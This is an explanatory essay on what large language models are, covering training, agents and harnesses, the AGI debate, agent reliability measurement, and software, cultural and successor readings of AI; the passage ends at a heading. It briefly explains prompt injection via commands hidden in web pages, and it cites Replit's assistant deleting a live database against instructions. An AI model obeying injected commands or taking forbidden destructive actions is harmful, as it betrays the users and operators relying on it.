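# What large language models are in history: software, general-purpose technology or successor species

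## What a large language model is, and what people say it is

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, reason and take actions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems for work and learning.

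The people who build and study large language models mostly agree about the engineering but disagree about what kind of thing it has produced. Some class the models with software, some with print, some with steam power and electricity, and some see them as the start of a species that will succeed humans. These views lead to different expectations. People who compare the models to electricity expect decades of slow adoption, while those who see a new species worry about who will end up in control.

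### How developers make a language model

Unlike ordinary software, whose rules a programmer writes, a neural network learns from examples. It consists of layers of simple units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Developers start with random weights and let an algorithm adjust them until the network does well on the examples. Most language models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more importance to the parts of a text that are relevant to the word being processed.

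The examples are text, which developers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes in a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then compares this with the token that did come next in the original and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln p(actual next token | all tokens before it)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The algorithm calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss slightly, makes the adjustments, and moves on to the next batch of text. Encoding information about grammar or chemistry lowers the loss on some text, so over trillions of tokens the weights come to encode a good deal about both, even though nothing in the procedure is specific to either.

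Companies at the frontier keep much of how they build their models private, so an open model is the best place to see the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model has 32 billion weights. It was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and scientific papers, then on a much smaller set of text rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and then on long documents, so that it could handle about 65,000 tokens at a time. The result of these stages is a base model, which continues text. If given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

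Further training turns the base model into one that answers prompts. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they show the model pairs of prompts and good responses and apply the same next-token loss as before. They then tune the model on preferences. In the older method, people compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The Olmo team used a shortcut called direct preference optimisation. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what text a model has trained on, describes this method as dropping the second network and adjusting the model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

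In the last stage, a rule-based checker replaces the reward model. The model attempts a problem many times, the checker tests whether the numerical answer is right or the code runs, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. This stage departs from prediction because the model learns to produce whatever works, rather than text like the examples it learned from earlier. Its solutions can include ones that no person wrote down, which makes it harder to describe language models purely as a digest of human writing.

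The run took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, with roughly 47 days spent on the base model and nine on everything after it. At $2 per chip-hour that comes to $2.75 million, excluding the research needed to develop the training method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The short final stages seem to matter out of proportion to their length. Olmo 3.1 Think, a version that had extra reinforcement learning and writes out its working before it answers, scored 78.1% on the 2025 edition of a hard American school mathematics contest. The previous generation's model of the same size scored 0.9%. The earlier stages also changed between the two models, so the later ones can't account for the whole improvement, but the Safety Report describes the same pattern across the industry. Since January 2025, gains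 have come increasingly from further training and from extra computation during use, and less from size alone.

### From model to agent

The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. The model produces a token, the computer adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. It cannot permanently learn a new skill from a conversation, and it can only produce tokens.

An agent is a language model that acts in a series of steps. Developers build one by wrapping the model in a harness, the ordinary program around it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a broken program. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model writes an instruction to run the tests. The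 harness runs them with ordinary code and calls the model again with the result added. This continues until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Anthropic's coding product, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

It isn't obvious whether an agent's abilities come from the model or the harness. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, notes that language models are mediocre at chess, but one that can download and run a chess engine will beat any human. A commentator's blog post, *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* (2026), gives another example. Language models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", and according to the post they never learned to count. Instead, developers began sending such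 questions to a piece of code, which made the model look more capable than it was. The post doesn't test this claim, and better training may explain some of the improvement. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes agency to the model and harness together, which seems the safer description. People who argue about "language models" may therefore be talking about different things, either a file of weights, which does nothing by itself, or that file in a harness with a browser and a code runner, which can carry out a long piece of work.

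### Two senses of "general"

The word "general" also causes confusion, because people apply it both to what a system can do and to how widely an economy uses it.

The "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to breadth of ability. METR's *AGI* gives the common definition, a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. (METR is a research group that measures what AI systems can do.) Definitions vary a good deal. One from 1997 covers systems usable wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind, and OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

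Breadth of use is the economists' sense. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that reached print in 1995, proposed that a few key technologies drive whole eras of growth, with the steam engine and the electric motor as past cases. They gave three criteria for a general-purpose technology:

- pervasiveness, meaning that many industries use it as an input
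- an inherent potential for technical improvement
- "innovational complementarities", meaning that when the technology improves, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive as well

Their theory depends mostly on the third criterion. For example, a better motor makes it worth redesigning machine tools, and the better tools then raise demand for motors. Motor makers and toolmakers benefit from each other's inventions, but neither collects the full benefit of its own. If they deal only at arm's length in the market, both therefore invest too little and too late.

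*AI and the Economy* (2026) states that AI meets all three criteria. The claim is easy to accept for the first two. For the third, the paper requires only "strong complementarities with other innovations", and it lists fields where AI enables new inventions, such as medicine and finance. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg required something measurable, a rise in research productivity in the industries that use the technology, and a list of fields doesn't establish that.

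Something can fit one sense without fitting the other. Electricity has no cognitive abilities, and a machine could match a person at every mental task even if hardly any firms bought it. But people confuse the two senses. The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines by their capacity to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* takes this for the economists' sense, but the Act's definition describes what a model is able to do, despite the label. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) has remarked, with some sarcasm, that the field coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence" in 2022 when it could have just retired "AGI".

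### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In early 2026 four scholars, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a Comment in *Nature* that artificial general intelligence already exists. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their core argument. They say we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. They add that we can't require a machine to be perfect or know every field, because no human meets that standard. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the Comment, describes three tiers of evidence: passing for human in conversation, performing at the level of experts, and making revolutionary discoveries. The four hold that current models meet the first two, and that few humans ever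 meet the third. Evidence for the first tier includes a March 2025 test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

In the comments under the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A big enough look-up table could give the right reply to every typed message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. So the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence in a machine, given what we know about how each came to produce it. This seems right as a point about concepts. But Maudlin also says language models show that an unintelligent system of practical size can produce mostly good outputs, which assumes that language models are unintelligent, the point in dispute. Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that the Comment defines AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, then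 dismisses the demand for those that need a body as anthropocentric.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), flatly deny that AGI has arrived. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, which good benchmark results don't establish. Their best evidence is a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement and the models tended to give confident verdicts. That is a difference in competence, even if intelligence needn't work the way it does in humans. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. A number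 like that reflects how fast firms adopt a technology and how well they use it, so it concerns whether AI is a general-purpose technology rather than whether it has general intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor would say it hardly matters whether a system is AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone* they find problems with all three kinds of definition. Definitions by economic impact, like OpenAI's, describe the state of the world and can't be tested on a system in a laboratory. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for instance, depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on people. Definitions by inner workings are very hard to check, and definitions by benchmark reward systems for beating benchmarks. A company's announcement of AGI would therefore give businesses and governments nothing to act on. They concede that AI systems able to improve themselves recursively could bring sudden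 changes, so early warning of that is worth having. But a system might be AGI without having this ability, or have it without being AGI. Toner also wants to replace the term with specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research.

### The four readings

In the software view, a language model is a new kind of program. Developers build it, release it in versions and run it on computers, as they do with other programs, but they write it differently. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds this view and calls language models "Software 3.0", which people program in plain English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines general-purpose AI systems as "software programmes", but about a page later it contrasts the way they learn with software engineering.

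Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large language models are a cultural technology, like writing, print, libraries and markets. They reason that a model is trained on what millions of people have written and makes it available to others in a new form. For them, asking whether a model is intelligent is a bit like asking whether a library is.

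People who see large language models as a general-purpose technology think the essential facts are about how industries adopt them, rather than about the models themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known proponents of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to bring transformation over decades, with people in control throughout, and they contrast this with visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

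That phrase is close to the successor reading, which holds that AI systems will take over humanity's leading place in the world. People who accept this reading disagree about whether to welcome the change or fear it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, welcomes it, though he doubts that language models in their present form will bring it about. The reading requires more than AGI in the sense that Chen and his co-authors defend, because even a very intelligent system may not take humanity's place if it forms no goals of its own. They grant that present models do not form such goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

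These readings exclude one another less than their holders' tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that "AI is normal technology" is at once a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. The other readings can be divided the same way. As descriptions, the first three are largely compatible, since a model can be built as software, draw on culture as its raw material, and have the effects of a general-purpose technology. Even someone who expects AI to become a successor species can agree that today's models are tools.

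Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people and organisations will stay in control of AI. If they are right, the successor reading is wrong about the period they consider. They don't claim to see beyond that period, and they present their forecast as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Prescriptions also depend on how much harm a mistaken forecast would do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Somebody who gave succession a one-in-ten chance might share their median forecast and still want some of those measures.

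### What the public compares AI with

Most people who use these systems have never encountered the four readings, but they make their own comparisons. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected these from 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, using samples that matched the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and education. They asked each participant to complete the sentence "AI is like…", discarded answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, and sorted most of the remaining 11,790 into 20 groups using a clustering program and their own judgement.

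The largest groups of answers compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). The tool, search-engine and computer groups together made up about a quarter of the answers and roughly match the software reading. Library (5%) and mirror (4%) are close to the cultural reading. Only 2% chose a lifeform that grows and may escape human control. The match is loose because the question was about "AI" in general and the brain group fits none of the four readings well.

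People's answers also changed over the period. Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each metaphor was by computing whether "he" or "she" was more likely than "it" to replace "AI", and found that the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. People more often compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. However, the competence that their metaphors implied fell by 8% over the same months.

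## Language models as software: Karpathy's "Software 3.0"

Andrej Karpathy gives the best-known version of the view that language models are software. He ran AI at Tesla after his first years at OpenAI, and has argued since 2017 that neural networks change how people write programs. He describes three stages of software, numbered like releases.

### From code to weights to English

Software 1.0 is ordinary code. A programmer writes explicit instructions in a language such as Python or C++, and each line narrows down what the program will do.

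In Software 2.0, the program is a neural network's weights, and the programmer collects examples of the desired behaviour and chooses a rough design for the network. In *Software 2.0* (2017), Karpathy compared training to compiling, which translates source code into a program a computer can run. The dataset corresponds to the source code and the weights to the compiled program, so a team changes the program's behaviour mostly by editing the data.

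Karpathy watched this happen at Tesla. The company's driver-assistance system began as a large body of C++ code with a few neural networks that interpreted camera images. As the networks improved, engineers used them for more tasks, such as combining the views from several cameras, and deleted the code that had done those tasks.

Software 3.0 came with large language models. In a June 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy pointed out that earlier neural networks each performed one fixed task, whereas a language model's task depends on its instructions. He concluded that a prompt is a program and that English has become a programming language. For example, to sort reviews into positive and negative in Software 1.0, a programmer writes rules about which words count as praise. In Software 2.0, the programmer labels thousands of reviews and trains a classifier on them. In Software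 3.0, the programmer describes the task to a language model, perhaps with a few examples.

Each stage has replaced the one before only in places, although the numbering suggests otherwise. The engineer Marton Trencseni (2025) replied that browsers, games and most business logic still run on conventional code. He thinks the bigger change is that programmers now write this code with a language model's help, which he calls "Software 1.5". Agents also depend on conventional code, because the harness is made of it. Karpathy doesn't really disagree, and he advised the founders to become fluent in all three kinds of programming.

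### Utilities, chip factories and operating systems

Karpathy also compared language models with three existing industries, beginning with utilities. A developer spends capital on training a model, much as a power company does on building a grid, and then charges customers per million tokens instead of per kilowatt-hour. Customers want a steady supply, fast response and constant quality. Karpathy calls an outage at a big provider an "intelligence brownout". The comparison is weaker for competition between providers. Power lines take up physical space, so a house normally has one grid connection, but a firm can have accounts with half a dozen model providers and switch between them in software. The comparison is about how companies sell the product, so it doesn't commit Karpathy to the view that AI will change industry as electricity did.

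Chip factories and AI laboratories both need enormous investment, and in both industries a few companies hold technical knowledge that rivals can't easily get. Karpathy compares a generation of chip-making technology to a training cluster of a given size. A laboratory that trains on Nvidia's chips is like a chip designer that owns no factory, and Google, which trains on chips it designs itself, is like Intel, which has its own factories. Karpathy says the comparison is imperfect because software is easier to change and therefore harder to defend from competitors. Anyone can download the Olmo 3 model, for example.

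Karpathy prefers the comparison with operating systems, because models sit at the centre of a complicated ecosystem of other software. The model is like the processor, and its context window (the text it can take in at once) is like working memory. Both markets have a few closed products and an open alternative, which among operating systems is Linux. A coding application can run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, as a text editor can run on Windows or a Mac. He compares the present to something like the 1960s, when computers were so expensive that users shared a central machine through terminals. Typing into a chat window reminds him of using a command line, and he thinks the equivalent of the personal computer is still to come.

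He also says that language models depart from this history in how they spread. Governments and large companies had computers long before consumers did, but language models first reached consumers, who used them for things like advice on boiling an egg.

Another mismatch matters more for the view of language models as software. An operating system keeps programs apart and enforces permissions, but a language model takes in the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as a single sequence of tokens, with no hard boundary between commands and data. An attacker can therefore hide a command in the web page and hope that the model acts on it. Developers can train models to resist this, and can limit the damage with ordinary permissions in the harness, but those permissions work because the harness enforces them as an operating system would.

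### Simulations of people

In the same talk Karpathy called language models "people spirits", meaning simulations of people with an element of chance. He thinks a network that learns to predict human writing acquires something like a human psychology. He said models recall far more than any person but also invent facts. They do some hard tasks better than experts but make mistakes no person would make, and they are gullible. They also resemble people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, because conversations don't change their weights.

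Karpathy's use of psychology to describe language models fits awkwardly with calling them software, since programmers don't normally need psychology to describe their programs. But the two views are compatible. A language model could be software that simulates people, as a weather model is software that simulates the atmosphere, although meteorologists wrote down the equations for the atmosphere and nobody has written any for people. Karpathy also recommends giving the model small pieces of work, checking each one, and letting the user set how much it may do alone, which sounds more like managing a junior colleague than running a program.

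Karpathy has since revised this view without abandoning it. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, an October 2025 essay, he largely accepted Richard Sutton's criticism that language models don't learn from experience as animals do. He said that developers are making ghosts, imperfect copies of humanity distilled from its documents. A month later he considered the usual comparisons of AI to electricity and the industrial revolution, but thought a new kind of computing was the best comparison because both computing and AI automate the processing of digital information. As a rule of thumb, he said, conventional software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. In 2017 the programmer supplied examples of the right behaviour, but in the last stage of training today's models, the programmer may supply only a test for success.

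### Files, products and liability

The clearest evidence for seeing language models as software is how companies handle them. A model is a file that its developer copies onto thousands of servers, labels with a version number, charges people to use and eventually withdraws, which nobody could do with a biological species. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 the following April, a schedule typical of software companies.

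European law classifies the models similarly. The EU's Product Liability Directive, revised in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The court can presume a defect if the technology's complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The rules exempt free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

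This supports the software reading less than it first appears, because the directive's definition of a product includes electricity as well as software. Counting as a product therefore doesn't show which of the two a language model resembles. The definition also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper wasn't a defective product just because its health column gave bad advice. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, a court could treat the advice as a software defect or as bad information, and the directive doesn't clearly settle which.

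A Canadian tribunal decided an easier case in 2024, in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. So a tribunal can assign legal responsibility without deciding whether a chatbot is intelligent.

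### A program without a specification

The main objection to classifying language models as software is that nobody specifies what a model should do in each situation. An ordinary program has at least a rough specification, and a bug is a departure from it. An engineer can usually trace the bug to particular lines of code and change them. With a language model, developers choose the data and the training method, then run tests to find out how the model behaves.

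In an early criticism of Karpathy's first essay, Vicki Boykis (2017), a machine-learning engineer, argued that the best way to understand software is to see how it is written and have access to source code that people can change. She quoted his admission that neural networks can "silently fail", for instance by absorbing biases from their training data.

Rabanser and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to borrow a definition from engineering. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. To calculate it, they need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face, and what range of conditions it has to handle. None of this is settled for agents. An agent might reach the right answer by an unsafe route, and it might encounter any web page or request.

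A prompt is a looser kind of instruction than a line of code, although defenders of the software reading can rightly reply that conventional specifications are also incomplete and that large programs often surprise their makers. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit, a coding company whose AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Removing the assistant's permission to delete the database would have prevented this, however the instructions were worded.

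### The agent reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues couldn't apply the classical definition, so they measured how agents behave when someone repeats or disturbs their tasks. They published the first version of their paper in February 2026. The final version, published later that year, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are among the newest.

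The team tested the agents on 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Earlier researchers had checked the airline tasks for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

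From this they calculated 12 measures under four headings:

- consistency, meaning whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated attempts
- robustness, meaning how much of its accuracy it keeps when conditions or wording change
- predictability, meaning whether its stated confidence matches its success
- safety, meaning how often it breaks rules such as refund limits, and how serious the breaches are

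The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time shows how the approach works. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, then for each task:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails every time. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Accuracy and consistency can therefore change independently. The first version of the study mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results, so its consistency figures, which ranged from 30% to 75%, are out of date.

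Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the corrected results for 15 agents. Their accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability. Over two years of releases, reliability has risen moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported from the first version that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and a seventh as fast on the other.

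These comparisons need some care because the scales differ. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for consistency, and even the weakest agent in the study scored 0.92 for robustness, which left little room to improve. Most of the gap between the least and most reliable agents comes from predictability, which is less independent of accuracy than the team intended. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always states 90% confidence would score 0.32 if it were right 16.7% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time, even if it were no better at recognising its own mistakes. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore reflect higher accuracy. This makes the exact size of the lag uncertain, and the agents' real progress in reliability might be even smaller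 than measured.

The rewording test is the most relevant to Karpathy's claim that English is now a programming language, because two wordings with the same meaning should be the same program. The agent with the highest overall reliability scored 0.84 on this measure, meaning it lost roughly a sixth of its accuracy when the wording changed. The agents handled broken tools much better. GPT-4o wrote the new wordings, and some may have changed the task slightly, but the weakest agent on this measure lost about a quarter of its accuracy.

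Some of the inconsistency has an ordinary technical cause. Where possible, the team set "temperature" to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens. Results still varied, because a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and one changed token can change the rest of the run. Reasoning models don't offer the setting, so deliberate randomness may explain some of their variation.

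Whether this matters depends on the use. An inconsistent coding assistant can still be useful because a programmer reviews its suggestions, but an agent that issues refunds has no such check. Unreliable parts also make larger systems harder to build. Kahn describes an analysis of three medical AI tools with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 97%, whose combined accuracy was only 74%. That figure is the product of the three accuracies, which assumes that the tools' errors are independent and that no tool corrects another's.

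In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), members of the team told the US standards agency NIST that autonomous work in critical settings will probably need reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, and that no current agent comes close. In a blog post on the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that agents would reach 100% within three years on a straight-line projection, but they expect slower progress because they think the step from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. They may be too pessimistic, since their data can't yet show which projection is right.

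### One model with two scores

Even a sound measurement of an agent may reveal little about the model inside it. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

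The main difference was the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, a process known as compaction. The two headline scores also used different amounts of reasoning, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

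| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness adds 35.9 percentage points at maximum effort and 61.5 with reasoning switched off, so the size of its effect depends on how much the model reasons. Extra reasoning makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

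OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why memory matters so much on this benchmark, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When the researchers kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that makes its models look good, but it also uses these settings in its products. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage without special help.

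In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. That gap of about 55 points is larger than the difference that changing the harness makes for Astra at maximum effort, so it would be wrong to conclude that the harness solved the puzzles. The headline of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* comes close to that conclusion, but the article makes the narrower point that many reports, including one of TNW's, had compared Astra's 99.9% from a different harness with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard one.

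The Provider Adapter contains no rules for playing these games. It lets the model reuse what it has already worked out, whereas a chess engine would supply the skill itself. Astra's ability to work out a game's rules seems to be in its weights, but it can't use that ability fully over a long game without the memory the harness provides. This fits Karpathy's comparison with amnesia well. His operating-system comparison needs a small correction, because the model still resembles the processor but the harness manages the memory.

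A model can also write part of the software around it. When ARC Prize tried Astra in a harness that let it run its own code, Astra wrote a route-finder, a combat solver and a program to predict guards' patrols for a maze game. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is the developer's own figure, and its meaning depends on which games the team used and how much help the harness gave.

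The reliability study has the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark, and ran OpenAI's models through Chat Completions, an older interface that OpenAI advises developers to avoid. The same weights might have produced more consistent agents in another harness, and the team plans to test commercial harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

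## Language models as a cultural technology, like print and markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues set out the cultural reading in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They class language models with print, markets and bureaucracies, and they think it's a mistake to treat such a model as an intelligent agent or an early version of one. Seven months later, Karpathy offered a similar picture of language models as ghosts distilled from humanity's documents.

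Henry Farrell is a political scientist, Alison Gopnik is a psychologist who studies how children learn, Cosma Shalizi is a statistician and James Evans is a sociologist. The idea of language models as a cultural technology was originally Gopnik's, and Shalizi calls it "Gopnikism".

### What makes a technology cultural

All technologies are cultural in the sense that people teach them to one another. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, defines cultural technologies more narrowly, as those that change how people pass on culture, such as writing, print and sound recording. Steam engines don't meet this definition, because they changed culture without being a means of transmitting it, though the border is blurry, since steam also drove printing presses.

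Farrell and colleagues add a second group, social technologies, which are institutions that gather information from many people and help them coordinate. Their main examples are markets, bureaucracies and elections. A language model resembles both groups. It gives people access to what others have written, as a library does, and reorganises what it takes in, as a market or a bureaucracy does. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

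Shalizi's technical argument is that a language model samples text. The prompt sets a condition, and the model draws a sample from the text likely to follow. Because it treats similar contexts alike, it can respond sensibly to prompts that never appeared in its training data. If someone tells it to be an agent, it produces the sort of text that follows a description of an agent, but this does not make it one. Shalizi denies that language models have beliefs, desires, or even goals in the sense that a thermostat has one. He considers worrying that they will become uncontrollable about as sensible as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue.

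Farrell and colleagues argue that language models, unlike agents, can't act on a changing world, build new theories of it, revise them as evidence comes in, or form new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do all this one day, but they don't think that making present models larger will produce such a system. In their view, people see chatbots as agents because storytellers have always used invented characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, to pass on information, and chatbots are successors to those characters.

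The thermostat claim is reasonable for a file of weights but doubtful for an agent in a harness. A coding agent that keeps changing a program until the tests pass is in the same kind of feedback loop as a thermostat, whether or not it has beliefs and desires.

Seeing the models as cultural technology also changes which problems look urgent. Farrell and colleagues expect a conflict, also found in earlier media, between people who produce information and companies that distribute it. Each needs the other, but each gains when the other charges less. They also ask whether the models will make culture more uniform, since a model is most accurate about what is common in its training data. Institutions such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks eventually limited the damage from earlier technologies, but only because people worked for a long time to create them.

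### Prices and other lossy summaries

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They argue that these models, like older institutions, work by coarse-graining, which means replacing something too complicated to handle with a simplified summary. The summary is lossy, so nobody can recover the original from it.

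A commodity's price, for example, can be the same under different levels of supply and demand, so someone who sees only the price can't tell which situation they are in. Suppose that at a price of p dollars, buyers want 100 − p tonnes of tin and mines offer 20 + p tonnes. The market settles at $40, where both quantities are 60 tonnes. Now suppose that a new use for tin adds 10 tonnes to what buyers want at every price, and a new mine adds 10 tonnes to what mines offer. Buyers and mines now trade 70 tonnes, but the price is still $40.

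For most purposes this doesn't matter, and the economist Friedrich Hayek thought it was the great strength of markets. A firm that makes tin cans needs to know what tin costs, but can ignore the mines and rival buyers that helped set the price. But the summary can leave out something important. If smelting tin produces carbon emissions that nobody has to pay for, the price omits that harm. Farrell and colleagues point out that markets won't correct this without outside action, such as a carbon tax. They give a similar account of the 2008 financial crisis, in which central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market.

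A language model summarises text much as a market summarises trades. The larger Olmo 3 model, for instance, was trained on about 170 tokens of text for every weight, so it can store only a small part of that text word for word. Training keeps the patterns that most improve prediction on average. Farrell and Shalizi infer that all such models will do worse in rare situations, with groups of people who seldom appear in the data, and with anything really new. They add that a model may give no sign when it reaches its limits.

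The other half of Farrell and Shalizi's argument concerns power, since a summary that seems technical can favour one side. Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers wouldn't need to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to qualify for a better grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how. Farrell and Shalizi expect citizens to have similar trouble with decisions that rely on a language model, because even its developers often can't say which details it discards.

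They apply this mostly to government. Branches of the American armed forces use different terms for the same things, and a language model should be good at translating between them, but it may hide real differences in how the branches work. A model that summarises thousands of public comments on a proposed rule will find the common complaints, but it may miss the one comment that identifies a problem nobody had thought of.

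The comparison with prices has limits. Prices and language models both leave out information, but language models also add false information, such as court cases that never happened. Prices also change within seconds as people trade, while Farrell and Shalizi note that the largest language models cost so much to train that companies update them only at long intervals. The broader claim about rare and new cases is more useful for judging their account because it could prove wrong.

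### The stochastic parrots argument

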